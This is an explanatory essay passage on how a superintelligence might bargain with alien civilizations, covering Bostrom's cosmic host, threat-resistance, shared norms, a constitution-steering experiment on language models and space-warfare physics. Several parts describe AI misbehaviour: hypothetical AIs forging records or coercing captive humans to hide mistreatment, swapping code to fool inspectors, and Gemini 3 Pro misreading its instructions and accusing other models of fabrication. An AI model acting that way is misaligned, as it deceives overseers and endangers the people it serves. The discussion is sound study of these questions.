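An AI could also announce in advance whom it will cooperate with. *Mitigating the damage from unaligned ASI by cooperating with aliens* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that humanity do this as soon as possible by broadcasting a message to other civilizations. The message would contain everything we know about aligning AI, as little as possible about how to build it, and a promise about how our AI will behave if we succeed in aligning it.

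Our AI would willingly share the universe with any AI aligned with its makers, if those makers had promised to do the same and built that promise into their AI. It would act against AIs that were not aligned with their makers. It would also act against aligned AIs whose makers had known of the promise but not made it, though perhaps less harshly. Acting against an AI could mean going to war with it or producing large amounts of whatever it most dislikes.

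The threat is supposed to make misaligned AIs behave differently. One that expected to meet powerful enforcers might prefer to modify itself to be partly aligned with its makers. A misaligned AI built on Earth, for example, might set something aside for humans in case it later met aliens who had made the promise. The threat would grow as more civilizations joined, which is why the proposal punishes those that stay out. The author assumes that an AI's resources grow with the cube of the time it has been expanding, so an AI that had been expanding for twice as long would have eight times the resources.

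The author doubted that anyone could send the message, since our ordinary radio signals should remain readable for only a few hundred light-years. The post half-jokingly considers using the Large Hadron Collider as an antenna, making the Sun appear to blink with a giant orbiting mirror, and writing the message into the DNA of hardy bacteria. It concludes that broadcasting the message, which was meant to help others build an aligned superintelligence, might require one.

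Commenters added that the intended audience, civilizations that have not yet built advanced AI, might not exist. Such civilizations are probably too rare to hear from each other, so a superintelligence running a huge telescope would most likely pick up the signal. The author conceded that the advice on alignment would then arrive too late. Silence from the aliens would not prove bad faith, because they might live on a planet with stronger gravity, beside a noisier star, with radio technology too poor for anyone to detect their reply.

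The source code of the aliens' AI is supposed to settle whether they made the promise. A commenter objected that the aliens' computers might normally run one program and replace it with another whenever a scanner came near. The author replied that theories of cooperation between superintelligences already assume that they can inspect each other's code. The commenter compared this assumption to a physicist's frictionless sphere. It makes a case easy to study, but nobody has a good theory of how agents should behave when they have only partial evidence about each other's code, as they probably would at a border.

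The proposal would also punish civilizations for something they could not do. The aliens' only workable way to align an AI might have been to train each version to imitate a person helped by the previous version, and they might not have known how to build a promise into the result. The author agreed that a reasonable attempt should be enough. But an attempt might have almost no chance of success and a good chance of making their AI misaligned, so requiring one could create the kind of AI that the proposal was meant to prevent.

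The most damaging objection is that the message contains a threat, which works only if the other side backs down, and we would be sending it while we were small and weak. A misaligned alien AI that had already spread across many galaxies could also make threats, such as torturing humans unless we helped it. It would be sensible for us to refuse, and the AI has the same reason to refuse us. The author accepted that the policy might rule out a compromise with such an AI and get us annihilated.

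The AI from Earth could keep the offer to share but drop the threat. It would promise to divide territory peacefully with anyone who did the same, whatever their origins, and otherwise to do only what it would have done anyway. This would remove the pressure on misaligned AIs, but the AI from Earth would no longer have to judge how well an alien civilization had aligned its machines.

### Open to compromise and hard to threaten

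An AI can be willing to accept 26 galaxies out of 100 and still be firm against threats, because the least it will accept and the way it responds to threats are separate parts of its policy.

The Nash solution alone does not separate compromise from giving in to threats. Suppose the alien vows to burn the whole cluster if talks fail. Neither side would then get anything without an agreement, and the AI's share under the Nash solution falls from 37 galaxies to 33. The alien gains about four galaxies from the vow, although keeping it would mean giving up an even chance of winning all 100. An AI can instead measure both sides' gains from what the alien would do if it had no hope of influencing anyone, which here is to fight an ordinary war. Such an AI still offers 63 galaxies after the vow and no more. It is as willing to compromise as before, though its refusal to give in to the threat can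 fail in the ways described earlier.

Cooperating only with those who cooperate can be both open and safe. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A program that reads its opponent's code could cooperate only with exact copies of itself, but no alien would have written an exact copy. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes programs that can cooperate even if their code is different. The simplest version cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. When two such programs play each other, a result in logic called Löb's theorem implies that each will find the proof, so both cooperate. Such a program never cooperates with one that defects against it.

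However, the Prisoner's Dilemma has one obvious cooperative outcome, while bargaining can have several. Even if two civilizations were certain of each other's good faith, they would still have to choose between giving the AI from Earth 26 galaxies and giving it 49. To make that choice, the AI needs a rule such as Yudkowsky's, which works better the more the two sides know about each other's payoffs.

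If the AI could not read the alien's code, it could still limit its risk by cooperating in small steps, perhaps withdrawing from one star system at a time and continuing only while the alien did the same. Cooperation requires even less trust if the AI's goals are resource-satiable, meaning that a limited amount of resources can satisfy them. An alien could offer such an AI 30 galaxies without knowing why it would accept, and the two could make peace even if the alien were stubborn or confused about game theory.

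## Respecting norms that older civilizations may share

Older civilizations that an AI from Earth meets may have dealt with each other for a long time, and may already share customs about territory, threats and newcomers. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) argues that we have moral and self-interested reasons to build an AI that would respect such customs. His argument is a draft in outline form, and many of its steps are only possibilities.

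### Why a cosmic host probably exists

The cosmic host is the being or group of beings whose preferences and agreements prevail at the largest scale. Bostrom takes that scale to include everything that exists, even other universes. Members of the host could be galaxy-spanning civilizations, superintelligent AIs, the operators of a simulation we live in, or gods.

He thinks a host probably exists because any one of several possibilities would be enough. If we live in a simulation, somebody is running it. If space is flat, uniform and simply connected, it is infinite and contains infinitely many advanced civilizations. Some theories of the early universe predict a vast number of other universes. Some religions describe a god who would qualify. Humans could also add a member to the host by building a superintelligence.

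Most of these beings could never turn up at a border.

| Possible members of the host | Could an outpost meet them? | How they could affect the AI from Earth |
|---|---|---|
| Civilizations within reach | Yes | Trade, war or exclusion |
| Civilizations out of reach or in other universes | No | Only through each side's predictions of the other |
| Operators of a simulation | No | By changing or ending the simulation |
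| Gods | Depends on the religion | Directly, perhaps after death |

Bostrom says the observable universe might contain other civilizations, but this is far from certain and arguably not even likely. His confidence that a host exists therefore rests mostly on beings that no outpost will ever meet. You could agree that a host exists and still think the AI from Earth will probably never deal with an older civilization.

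*God, the Cosmic Host, and AI Creation* (2024) treats the host as something that functions as God. It argues that it is incoherent to trust in a superhuman future for humanity while doubting that superhuman intelligence already exists. Even if that is right, it doesn't help an outpost predict what its neighbours will accept.

### How the host could come to have norms

Civilizations that ignored or fought each other might have no shared norms to respect. Bostrom allows for this, and describes possible hosts that range from open conflict to complete unity. He suggests that two kinds of process could move a host towards unity.

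The first is convergence. Sufficiently enlightened minds may all end up wanting the same things, or societies that take advice from AI and can redesign themselves may drift towards the same values. Human societies have not converged much, but Bostrom considers this weak evidence against convergence because technology is about to change the conditions. Nearly all failures to align AI might also produce AIs with the same goal, whichever civilization built them.

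Sharing a goal would not always help. If every AI wants high reward for itself, their goals are the same in one sense, but each still wants the galaxies the others hold. Bostrom makes this point himself, and adds that such AIs would prefer a newcomer that wanted *them* to get high reward.

The second process is coordination between members that want different things. Those that meet could develop norms as humans do, by dealing with each other, and those that cannot meet might each adjust to what they predict the others will do. Even enemies may favour a common norm, just as two countries at war may both wish that somebody strong enough would force them to stop.

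Bostrom also argues that the host may care about places it does not control, including ours. It could influence them by treating newcomers according to how it expects they behaved before it could reach them. A young civilization may come within reach later, and one way he says this could happen is through physical contact with a more advanced civilization.

### Why we would have reason to respect them

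If older civilizations treat newcomers according to whether they follow the rules, a newcomer has a prudential reason to follow them. The moral reasons are more complicated, and Bostrom gives three alternatives so that his conclusion does not depend on one theory of ethics.

Morality might consist partly of what the widest community agrees on, perhaps in an idealized form. Cosmic norms would then be part of what "right" and "wrong" mean.

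Alternatively, ordinary duties to cooperate might extend to the host. If you share a sleeping compartment on a train with several people who all want the window open, you have some reason to leave it open, even if you are strong enough to close it. Guests and new immigrants have similar reasons to follow rules they had no part in making. But these examples assume that the other party was there first, which would not be true if an alien and the AI from Earth reached an empty cluster of galaxies at the same time.

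Finally, moral truth might not depend on what anyone thinks, but the host might know more about it than we do. Bostrom asks why our species, with its peculiar evolution and troubled history, should be a more reliable judge than the average member of the host. One answer, which he accepts as possible, is that many members might be misaligned AIs. An AI that cares only about making paperclips could be better than us at physics and still have no interest in what is right.

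Bostrom argues that we can leave these decisions to a wiser AI that learns the norms only if that AI is disposed to follow them. Its self-interested reasons for following them may depend on uncertainty and disappear as it learns more. For example, an AI that behaves well only because a stronger civilization might exist could stop once it finds that it is the strongest. Moral reasons would remain after that discovery, but only for an AI with moral motives.

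### The good cosmic citizen

Bostrom concludes that we should aim to build a superintelligence that is a "good cosmic citizen". It would respect the host's norms, cooperate widely, and contribute to the good of others without pushing too hard for its own way. It could still use some of its resources for its own purposes, as far as the norms allow. If other members of the host were in conflict, it might help them reach a settlement, though he warns that clumsy meddling could worsen the conflict or draw it into the fighting.

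The AI would also accept that it cannot choose how much its own wishes count. Bostrom lists possible rules, such as one vote per person, one per civilization or one per joule of free energy, or extra votes for civilizations that arose earlier. He thinks we should not pick the rule that seems fairest to us and insist on it. Suppose the AI from Earth and an alien civilization divided 100 disputed galaxies in proportion to their votes, and the aliens already held nine times as many galaxies as the AI. The AI would get 50 of the disputed galaxies under one vote per civilization, but about 10 under one vote per joule, if free energy is proportional to galaxies held.

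Bostrom thinks the host may care more about how cooperative a new AI is than about what it wants. An AI with odd goals could be a good trading partner, while a quarrelsome one would be a nuisance even if its goals were admirable. He expects cooperativeness to depend partly on the AI's decision theory and partly on whether its goals can be satisfied with limited resources. If misaligned AIs tend to want unlimited resources, the host may hope that we succeed in aligning ours. But if misaligned AIs all want the same thing and make up most of the host, it may hope that we fail.

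He also suggests that hard maximizing, or always trying to get the most for one's own goals, could itself be wrong. The host might judge how we reached a decision as well as what we decided. "Game theory may be morally suspect," he writes. This is a problem for anyone who wants to respect cosmic norms only because doing so serves their goals. An AI that gives up half a cluster only after calculating that a war would go badly is behaving peacefully, but perhaps not with the attitude the host wants. An alien would also find it much harder to verify the AI's reasons than to see where its ships stop.

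### A ladder of assumptions

In March 2026, a critique of Bostrom's draft appeared alongside *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*, a project that tests his idea on language models. The critique sets out the argument as a ladder in which each assumption depends on the ones below it:

1. Advanced civilizations are rational in a sense that we would recognise.
2. Some of them can coordinate on a large scale.
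3. They have stable preferences about the cosmos as a whole.
4. Some of those preferences bind us, morally or as a matter of prudence.
5. A superintelligence could discover what they are.

If each assumption had a 90 percent chance of being true given the ones below it, the chance that all five are true would be about 59 percent. At 70 percent each, it would be about 17 percent. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how quickly this kind of argument can weaken.

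According to the critique, the first assumption is doubtful because many organisms thrive on simple rules that suit their surroundings, and human-style technology may be an accident of our evolution. This objection matters less at a border between civilizations, because a civilization that has crossed millions of light-years must be good at choosing ways to achieve its goals, whatever else it is like.

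The third assumption is weaker. Some advanced civilizations might hide, or refuse on principle to interfere with others. Some might hibernate for billions of years, until the universe cools and computing takes less energy, and then disagree with whatever the others had settled. If the host were a small minority of advanced civilizations, its agreements would have less moral authority over the rest.

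### Three ways for norms to form

Norms could form through contact, as they do on Earth, when parties of comparable strength deal with each other repeatedly. Distance makes this difficult, because messages may take so long that most dealings are close to one-off, and each side can check the other's conduct only near their shared border. These norms would therefore probably concern things visible from an outpost, such as where the frontier lies and which weapons the other side uses.

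They could also form through influence, when a civilization shapes what happens outside its territory without governing it. Great powers on Earth have often done this because it took fewer resources than conquest. If influence doesn't take fewer resources than conquest in space, there will be less of it.

The third way is mutual modelling, in which minds predict each other instead of communicating, as in acausal trade. The critique calls this the most speculative way because the minds must be similar enough to predict each other well.

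The critique defines a norm as a standard that several parties understand, expect each other to follow, and maintain by restraining or punishing one another. A rule that holds only because a stronger party can impose it with almost no effort or risk is domination. The difference affects Bostrom's argument because domination gives the weaker side a prudential reason to comply but much less of a moral one. A civilization with a billion-year head start might be so much stronger than the AI from Earth that what it called a norm would be domination.

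Even a real norm can conflict with a policy of refusing threats. Punishing a newcomer usually takes more resources than it recovers, so the enforcers would not do it unless they hoped to influence somebody. That makes the prospect of punishment a threat, and an AI that never gives in to threats would have to defy the norm. The AI could avoid this conflict by obeying rules that it would have agreed to before knowing whether it would be the newcomer or the enforcer. It could then respect a ban on burning stars that applied to everyone, while refusing demands for tribute from whoever arrived first.

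### Following norms that nobody has told us

Humility towards the host is of little practical use unless we know what the host wants. Bostrom's draft gives few details, but in 2022 he guessed that we should avoid harming things the host probably cares about, seek cooperation that benefits everyone, contribute resources to a common pool, and be willing to listen. The candidates in the 2026 critique are keeping accurate beliefs, giving some weight to every being that can be harmed, putting the prevention of extreme suffering first, cooperating with distant peers, and avoiding irreversible steps. Many philosophers on Earth already favour most of these norms, which could mean that the norms are universal or that we are projecting our values onto aliens.

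*Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* offers a method for working out some norms without meeting anyone. It relies on Schelling points, like the one Yudkowsky hoped would settle what is fair. Two people who have to meet in Paris but cannot communicate will probably both choose the Eiffel Tower at noon. If ten strangers have to join them, the Eiffel Tower becomes an even safer choice.

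The same reasoning can apply to a moral question. Suppose members of every plausible civilization were asked whether stealing is good or bad, and all of them knew that everyone was trying to give the most common answer. Stealing here means crossing another agent's resource boundaries without permission, in a way that upsets expectations about who controls what. Any civilization needs to be able to rely on some such expectations, so it is easy to explain why many would have norms against stealing, but hard to describe one that lasts while openly holding that stealing is good. Anyone can notice this difference and expect others to notice it, so "bad" becomes the obvious answer. A similar argument implies that mutually beneficial trade is good.

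This gives less protection than it may seem to. A civilization that forbids stealing among its own members but robs outsiders could recognise "stealing is bad" as the common answer and keep robbing them. The method can also mislead us when we can't understand the best arguments. Suppose 10 percent of civilizations call something good for a simple reason, 20 percent call it bad for another simple reason, and 70 percent call it good for a reason too complex for us to follow. We would probably guess that the common answer is "bad" and be wrong. Older civilizations are the most likely to have such complex reasons.

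A commenter on *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* objected that stealing may seem an important idea only because of what humans and our present civilization are like. There may be other norms that we would never think of. *Acausal normalcy* extends the idea of shared norms to civilizations that never meet. One commenter on it imagined that most such civilizations might hate logarithmic spirals for a reason we have not discovered.

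The norms that seem easiest to guess also settle the fewest questions about a border. A ban on stealing is useful because it would require the AI from Earth to leave the alien's galaxies alone. But it would not help the two sides divide the empty cluster between them, because taking half of it is theft only if somebody already has a claim to that half.

### Impostors

If an AI defers to norms that older civilizations may share, every alien has a reason to invent such norms. Suppose the AI would normally insist on 50 of 100 galaxies. An alien tells it that all the older civilizations follow a rule that newcomers take 30, and that they will jointly seize all 50 if the AI insists on them. Yielding would lose the AI 20 galaxies. Refusing would lose it 50 if the claim is true and none if it is false, so the AI should yield if the chance that the claim is true exceeds 40 percent.

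Now suppose that one alien in ten belongs to such a community. If only those aliens made the claim, the AI should believe it and yield. But if aliens know that the AI will yield, the other nine can each gain 20 galaxies by lying. Once they all lie, the claim has only a 10 percent chance of being true, and the AI should refuse. The AI would need evidence to change its mind, and an honest alien would have to be at least six times as likely as a liar to be able to produce that evidence.

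An alien that says older civilizations share a rule could be lying, and its records could be forged. Better evidence would be that other civilizations along the frontier already follow the rule, especially if it has at some point worked against the alien's interests. Collecting that evidence could take millions of years. Until the AI has some, it could defer only to norms it worked out before contact, such as leaving occupied systems alone. It loses little by following those, and a dishonest alien cannot change them.

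### Keeping its makers alive to protect its reputation

A related argument holds that an AI from Earth might spare humans even if it did not care about them at all, because it could not be sure that nobody would ever find out if it killed them. If it later met a civilization that disapproved of the killing, it could face punishment or lose the chance to trade. Killing humans is also irreversible, and keeping them alive takes few resources.

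The strength of this reason depends on the AI's decision theory. An AI that follows causal decision theory would spare humans only if it expected that to cause others to treat it better later. One that follows evidential decision theory might or might not spare them, since ruthlessness could also be evidence of success. An AI that follows functional or updateless decision theory might have the strongest reason to spare them, if it thinks its choice mirrors those of similar AIs elsewhere and would prefer a universe full of AIs that can get along.

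Sparing humans seems worthwhile as insurance because it would take so little of the AI's resources. Suppose the AI expects to control 100,000 galaxies, near the low end of the estimates from the grabby aliens model, and sets aside one for humans. That is 0.001 percent of its resources. Sparing humans is then worthwhile if killing them has more than a one in a thousand chance of giving the AI a reputation that loses it even 1 percent of its territory.

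But because sparing humans takes so few resources, it reveals little about the AI. An untrustworthy AI would spare them too, so an alien that found humans alive could not tell whether the AI was trustworthy. Treating humans very generously would be better evidence. The argument could still work if aliens punished AIs for killing their makers, regardless of what the killing revealed about the AIs' character.

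The alien would also have to know how the humans were doing, which is extremely difficult at a border. Suppose the two home worlds are a billion light-years apart and both frontiers move at nine-tenths of lightspeed. When the frontiers meet, the light arriving from Earth left it about 56 million years after the expansion began. A visible-light telescope there would have to be about 0.3 light-years across to make out something a kilometre wide on Earth. In practice, the alien would depend on records that the AI supplied. The AI could forge them, or keep a few people in misery and force them to look happy on camera. The argument's proponent has no strong answer to this, but suggests that an AI which had really spared its makers would welcome outside observers and leave durable records.

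Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AIs might inspect each other's minds. If so, the alien could judge trustworthiness directly, and an alien AI that was misaligned with its own makers would have little reason to care what had happened to humanity. The proponent replies that an AI might refuse inspection because it would reveal weaknesses. That is plausible, but an AI could have the same worry about letting observers tour its home territory.

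Operators of a simulation would not have these difficulties, since they could see everything. But they might be testing for ruthlessness instead of mercy. An AI that doesn't know which they are testing for has some reason to delay an irreversible act, but only while it remains uncertain. The AI might also decide that humans were dangerous because they could build a rival AI or side with an alien.

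*Epistle to the Successors*, which reworks letters written to future AIs in 2021 and 2023, proposes putting such arguments into AI training data in the hope of influencing what AIs value. This would take little effort, but the argument gives a misaligned AI only a weak reason to keep some humans alive and almost no reason to let them live well.

### Steering language models towards cosmic norms

*Cosmic Host Moral Parliament* tested whether written instructions could make current AI give weight to cosmic norms. It began with 37 principles modelled on an early constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models. Language models playing six delegates, from a Kantian to a representative of the cosmic host, proposed amendments to each principle. Another model combined the amendments into one document, assuming either a 10 percent or a 90 percent chance that the host exists.

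The researcher then gave these constitutions to various models and asked them to choose between courses of action in 30 scenarios. Language models had written the scenarios using ideas from science fiction, fantasy and indigenous stories. In each scenario, one option put human welfare first, another put reducing suffering first, and a third followed the host's presumed wishes. The models answered most sets of scenarios three times.

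Without a constitution, few models chose the cosmic option often. Google's Gemini 3 Pro chose it 18 percent of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 about 7 percent, and two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 between 0 and 11 percent. Claude models tended to favour human welfare, and the GPT models favoured reducing suffering.

The 90 percent constitution raised Gemini 3 Pro's figure to 35 percent, and the 10 percent constitution lowered it by 15 points. Claude Opus 4.6 moved by only 3 points. Its predecessor, Opus 4.5, shifted much of its focus away from human welfare, but mostly towards reducing suffering. GPT-5.1 chose the cosmic option less often than before. Gemini's answers were also unusually divided. Even with the 90 percent constitution, it ranked the cosmic option last in 53 percent of cases.

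The researcher also wrote a constitution that did not mention aliens, simulations or a cosmic host. Its instructions were to choose policies the model would want similar agents everywhere to adopt, and to keep its commitments. Several models chose the cosmic option even more often with this version.

| Model | Change with the 90% constitution | Further change with cosmic content removed |
|---|---|---|
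| Gemini 3 Pro | +17 points | +8 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +12 points | +14 points |
| OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct | +7 points | +13 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +3 points | +3 points |

This suggests that Gemini was responding to general reasoning about policies and not just to talk of aliens. A separate test on decision theory problems supports this, since the 90 percent constitution moved Gemini 3 Pro's answers 29 points towards evidential decision theory. OLMo, an open model, moved the other way on that test, so its result may mean little.

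Another possible explanation is that the version without cosmic content also left out passages about human welfare and a rule that preventing extreme suffering came before everything else. That rule mattered in at least one scenario, where the cosmic option was to keep an engine running although trillions of simulated beings were suffering. Several models chose that option without a constitution but rejected it with the 90 percent constitution, citing the ban on severe suffering.

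Models that discussed the cosmic host at length tended to advise developing at home first, rather than broadcasting to the stars or expanding aggressively. When two copies of Claude Opus 4.1 debated Bostrom's paper, the copy meant to be sympathetic had largely conceded to the critic after about two dozen turns. Gemini 3 Pro raised the concern that an AI trained to expect other civilizations to be polite would reveal its location to hostile ones. These views may come from safety training or science fiction, and they are weak evidence about what a superintelligence would conclude.

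The researcher describes the work as exploratory. Three runs of 30 scenarios give only 90 answers, so a shift of 3 points amounts to about three answers and one of 17 points to about fifteen. Language models wrote the scenarios and most of the constitutions, so the tests may partly measure how models respond to each other's fiction. The models read the constitutions only in the prompt, and training on them might have had a different effect. It is also unclear whether the models were reasoning or imitating the prompt. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have since replaced these models with more capable ones, and the ranking may not hold for them. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the immediate successor to Gemini 3 Pro, leaned less towards the cosmic option.

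An AI that is easy to steer towards cosmic norms may also be easy to deceive about them. In one panel discussion, Gemini 3 Pro had a constitution that gave the cosmic host a 10 percent chance of existing, but the model insisted that the figure was 90 percent. When two other models quoted the correct passage, it accused them of making it up. If an AI can misread its own instructions in favour of a higher authority, an alien that claims to speak for that authority may not need much evidence to persuade it.

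Deference could do harm even if the AI never met an alien. The researcher expected the 90 percent constitution to give human welfare much less weight than the 10 percent one, and found that it did. Bostrom imagines, as an extreme case, a superintelligence that would shut itself down if it concluded that the host preferred it not to exist, and he mentions this as a reason for the host to welcome such an AI. But if the AI shut itself down because it was mistaken about beings that might not exist, that would be a disaster for the people who had come to rely on it.

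## Expanding early to hold more at contact

A norm against stealing would protect whatever each side held at contact, which is one reason to hold a lot by then. A better reason may be that a settled galaxy could be very hard to take by force. If so, whoever arrives first keeps it, with or without shared norms. On this view, the AI from Earth should start spreading soon and travel fast, because a civilization with more galaxies at contact also has a better outside option if talks fail.

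### What an earlier start is worth

Expanding quickly could give an AI more galaxies, more time to prepare their defences, and a stronger position in talks, but not always all three. For example, an AI that reaches a galaxy just before the aliens do gains the galaxy but has no time to fortify it. An AI whose goals need only limited resources might have little use for the extra galaxies but still want the security.

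The effect on bargaining also depends on the AI's goals. In the earlier dispute over 100 galaxies, the AI from Earth valued x galaxies at √x and got only 37 under the Nash solution, because a lost war would have left it with nothing. Suppose it already holds another 100 galaxies that the alien cannot take. It now values the outcome at √(100 + x), so losing a war would hurt it less, and its share rises to about 48. If it already held 1,000 galaxies, it would get almost 50. An AI that values every galaxy equally gets 50 however much it already holds, so more territory helps it in talks only if it also improves its chances in a war.

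Territory is easier to verify than a disposition, because an alien can see which galaxies the AI has settled without reading its code.

### Why a settled galaxy may be hard to take

The argument that a civilization can keep the territory it reaches first rests largely on one essay, *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, by the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025). Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that also publishes on the long-term future, presented the analysis in a June 2026 episode. Millidge imagines a war between the Milky Way and the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light-years away. Each galaxy belongs to a civilization that has invented everything useful and can harness the energy of its whole galaxy, and nothing travels faster than light. There are three kinds of weapon to consider.

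Lasers give no warning, since the first light to arrive is the attack. If an attacker could combine the output of collectors around a great many stars, Wiblin says, it could deliver 10³⁵ watts to a target the size of a planet. Blowing the Earth apart takes about 2 × 10³² joules, so the beam would do it in about two thousandths of a second. (He says microseconds, but his own figures give milliseconds.)

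But a laser beam cannot change course. The attacker sees its target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. By then, a habitat drifting unpredictably at one metre per second could be up to about 1,000 times the Earth–Sun distance from its expected position. Lasers therefore mainly threaten stars, planets and whatever is built around them.

Projectiles travelling near lightspeed can carry sensors and steer towards a moving target, but they are slower than light, so the defender may see them coming. One launched from Andromeda at nine-tenths of lightspeed would arrive more than a quarter of a million years after the light from its launch. A laser can blind its sensors and push it off course by boiling material off one side. The defender does not have to destroy it, because a projectile that misses flies on into empty space.

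An invasion fleet has to carry whatever it needs to slow down, and its exhaust as it brakes would be visible for thousands of years. It would arrive without a supply line in a galaxy full of its enemy's industry. Wiblin thinks fleets would matter only late in a war, after other weapons had weakened the defender.

A defender can best prepare by ceasing to live around stars. It could extract their hydrogen and divide it among billions of mobile habitats, each with enough fuel for billions of years. It would also need sensors throughout the galaxy, clouds of dust along the likely approaches, weapons hidden for a counterattack, and a way to hunt down any self-replicating machine that got in and began building. Millidge concludes that an attacker would use far more resources than a prepared defender, and probably more than it would gain by conquering the galaxy, so even an AI that only wanted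 to make paperclips would make more of them by not attacking.

### Objections to the physics

An unsigned critique, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, lists nine objections to Millidge's essay. The largest is that his laser beams would spread too much to work between galaxies. The standard formula for the radius of a beam's spot is 1.22λL/A, where λ is the wavelength, L the distance and A the width of the transmitter. According to the critique, Millidge assumed that a transmitter 1,000 km wide could hit a spot a few hundred kilometres across in the next galaxy. For infrared light with a wavelength of one micrometre, the formula gives a spot about 29 million km in radius, so the critique is right that this would not work.

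The critique then overcorrects by putting the required width at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ metres, when its own formula gives about 10¹¹ metres for a spot 300 km in radius. A swarm of collectors around a single star could be that wide, which is roughly two-thirds of the distance from the Earth to the Sun. A target as big as the Earth would need a transmitter only about 4.5 million km across. Keeping such an array in step to within a fraction of a wavelength might still be impossible.

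Transmitters scattered across a galaxy would not need to communicate during a battle, so the long signal delays between them would not prevent a coordinated attack. The attacker could fix a schedule thousands of years ahead, and each star's array could aim at the target independently.

The critique also disputes that projectiles are easy to deflect. Suppose a million-tonne projectile is moving at nine-tenths of lightspeed, and a defender engages it one light-hour out and needs it to miss by 100 km. The defender must give it a sideways speed of 25 metres per second, which the critique estimates would take 10²⁰ joules. That is a lot of energy, but only a millionth of the roughly 10²⁶ joules the attacker has put into the projectile's motion. If the defender engaged it a light-year out, the push could be thousands of times weaker, unless the projectile had enough fuel to steer back.

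Millidge suggested sheltering important things behind a black hole, but gravity bends light around a massive object and concentrates it on the far side, as astronomers routinely observe. Dispersal does not hide a civilization either, because scattered habitats give off as much waste heat as a compact civilization would. Scattered habitats can still dodge lasers, which are aimed using old information, but a projectile with heat sensors could find them.

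The critique rejects several of Millidge's steps but also concludes that the defender probably has the advantage. Both analyses are informal and assume no unknown physics, which is a strong assumption about civilizations millions of years older than ours.

### Where the defender's advantage runs out

According to the critique, Millidge's assumption that the two civilizations are about equally strong is circular. One might well be much stronger than the other. Suppose a defender can hold off an attacker that uses 20 times as many resources. A neighbour with 100,000 galaxies could in principle use far more than that to overrun a single galaxy. But if the defender used everything it had, the attacker would use up 20 galaxies' worth of resources to win one, a net loss. Better technology could change this by removing the defender's 20-fold advantage.

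Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, gives a different reason why conquest might not benefit the invader. A civilization able to turn matter into energy could burn its own resources rather than surrender them, which would leave the invader worse off than if it had stayed at home. This threat deters an invader only if it wants the resources and believes the defender would rather leave a galaxy empty than let aliens have it. An AI that cared about other civilizations might not have that preference.

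Millidge allows for two exceptions: an attacker that hates the defender enough to attack even at a loss, and a defender too young to have prepared. The second exception matters here because the youngest settlements of an expanding civilization are at its border. If the two civilizations started a billion light-years apart and each frontier moved at nine-tenths of lightspeed, the galaxies that the AI from Earth reached in the last million years before contact would make up only about half a percent of its territory. Most of the rest would have had much longer to prepare.

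Even an AI that is safe from conquest can be threatened. Blowing up the Earth would take about a week of the Sun's output at full efficiency. An alien that could not take a single galaxy from the AI might therefore be able to destroy the AI's planets with very little energy, which would make its threats hard to deter. Holding more galaxies would not prevent this, so the AI would have to move what it valued away from predictable orbits, or fall back on threat-resistance and surrogate goals.

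### How fast anything can spread

If arriving first matters, the next thing to know is how much speed a civilization can buy. Sandberg starts with energy. Suppose a civilization makes a share p of its matter into probes and converts the rest into energy to launch them. If nothing goes to waste, the probes reach a speed of

v = c√(1 − p²).

A civilization that makes half of its matter into probes can send them at 87 percent of lightspeed, and one that makes a tenth into probes can send them at 99.5 percent. For the probes to reach every destination at the same moment, with the farthest ones traveling close to lightspeed, a civilization should make about 27 percent of its matter into probes. One solar system's matter would then be enough to send at least 5,000 tonnes to every star in the reachable universe.

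Stopping a probe is harder than launching it, because the probe has to carry whatever it uses to brake. The table applies Sandberg's formulas to three speeds. The ideal rocket turns all its fuel into light.

| Cruising speed | Mass sent per tonne delivered, ideal rocket | Mass sent per tonne delivered, fusion rocket | Heating by gas between the stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of lightspeed | 1.7 tonnes | 100 tonnes | 2 times sunlight at Earth |
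| 87% of lightspeed | 3.7 tonnes | 64,000 tonnes | 34 times |
| 94% of lightspeed | 5.8 tonnes | 2.7 million tonnes | 110 times |

A probe might avoid most of this by braking against thin gas with a magnetic sail, or by letting the expansion of space slow it down.

Dust also limits how fast probes can fly. Sandberg estimates that a probe survives a collision if the grain's energy is less than the energy that holds the probe together. For a diamond probe hitting a 2.5-microgram grain, the speed limit is 13 percent of lightspeed if the probe weighs 30 grams, 63 percent if it weighs one kilogram, and 97 percent if it weighs ten kilograms. Shielding would let probes fly faster. If the risk of losing a probe is high, the civilization has to send spares, and the number it needs grows exponentially with distance.

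A group can often reach a distant star sooner if it gathers resources before leaving. In one of Sandberg's examples, two groups race to a star 200 light-years away. One has most of a solar system's resources and leaves at once at 83 percent of lightspeed, arriving after 240 years. The other can reach only 55 percent, so leaving at once would get it there in 361 years. If it first collects resources from nearby stars, it can travel faster and arrive after 214 years, including the time spent collecting. It arrives before the first group if it collects for between about 7 and 40 years.

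Stopping helps on long journeys too. Because space is expanding, a probe launched at half the speed of light can travel at most about 4 billion light-years without stopping. If it stops every billion years to refuel and speed up again, it can reach 7.5 billion light-years.

Over a billion light-years, ships that travel near lightspeed can make up for leaving ten years late by going just 3 metres per second faster. A late civilization might be unable to go faster if dust already limited its ships' speed, but the example shows how small ten years are on this scale.

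### What changes when aliens are expected

For an expanding civilization with no competitors, delay matters only because the expansion of space carries distant galaxies out of reach. Sandberg estimates that even a civilization travelling at lightspeed could reach no farther than about 15 billion light-years. Each year of delay shortens that distance by one light-year, which removes about 1 part in 5 billion of the reachable volume.

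Competition makes galaxies at middle distances the most urgent to reach. Nobody else is likely to reach the few nearby galaxies first, and somebody will probably have taken the many very distant ones before our probes arrive. Sandberg concludes that a civilization that wants to pre-empt others should concentrate on distances close to the typical gap between civilizations. If it doesn't know that gap, it should spread its launches over many distances. If civilizations are so rare that their frontiers would never meet, it can ignore competitors.

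### What a year of delay loses

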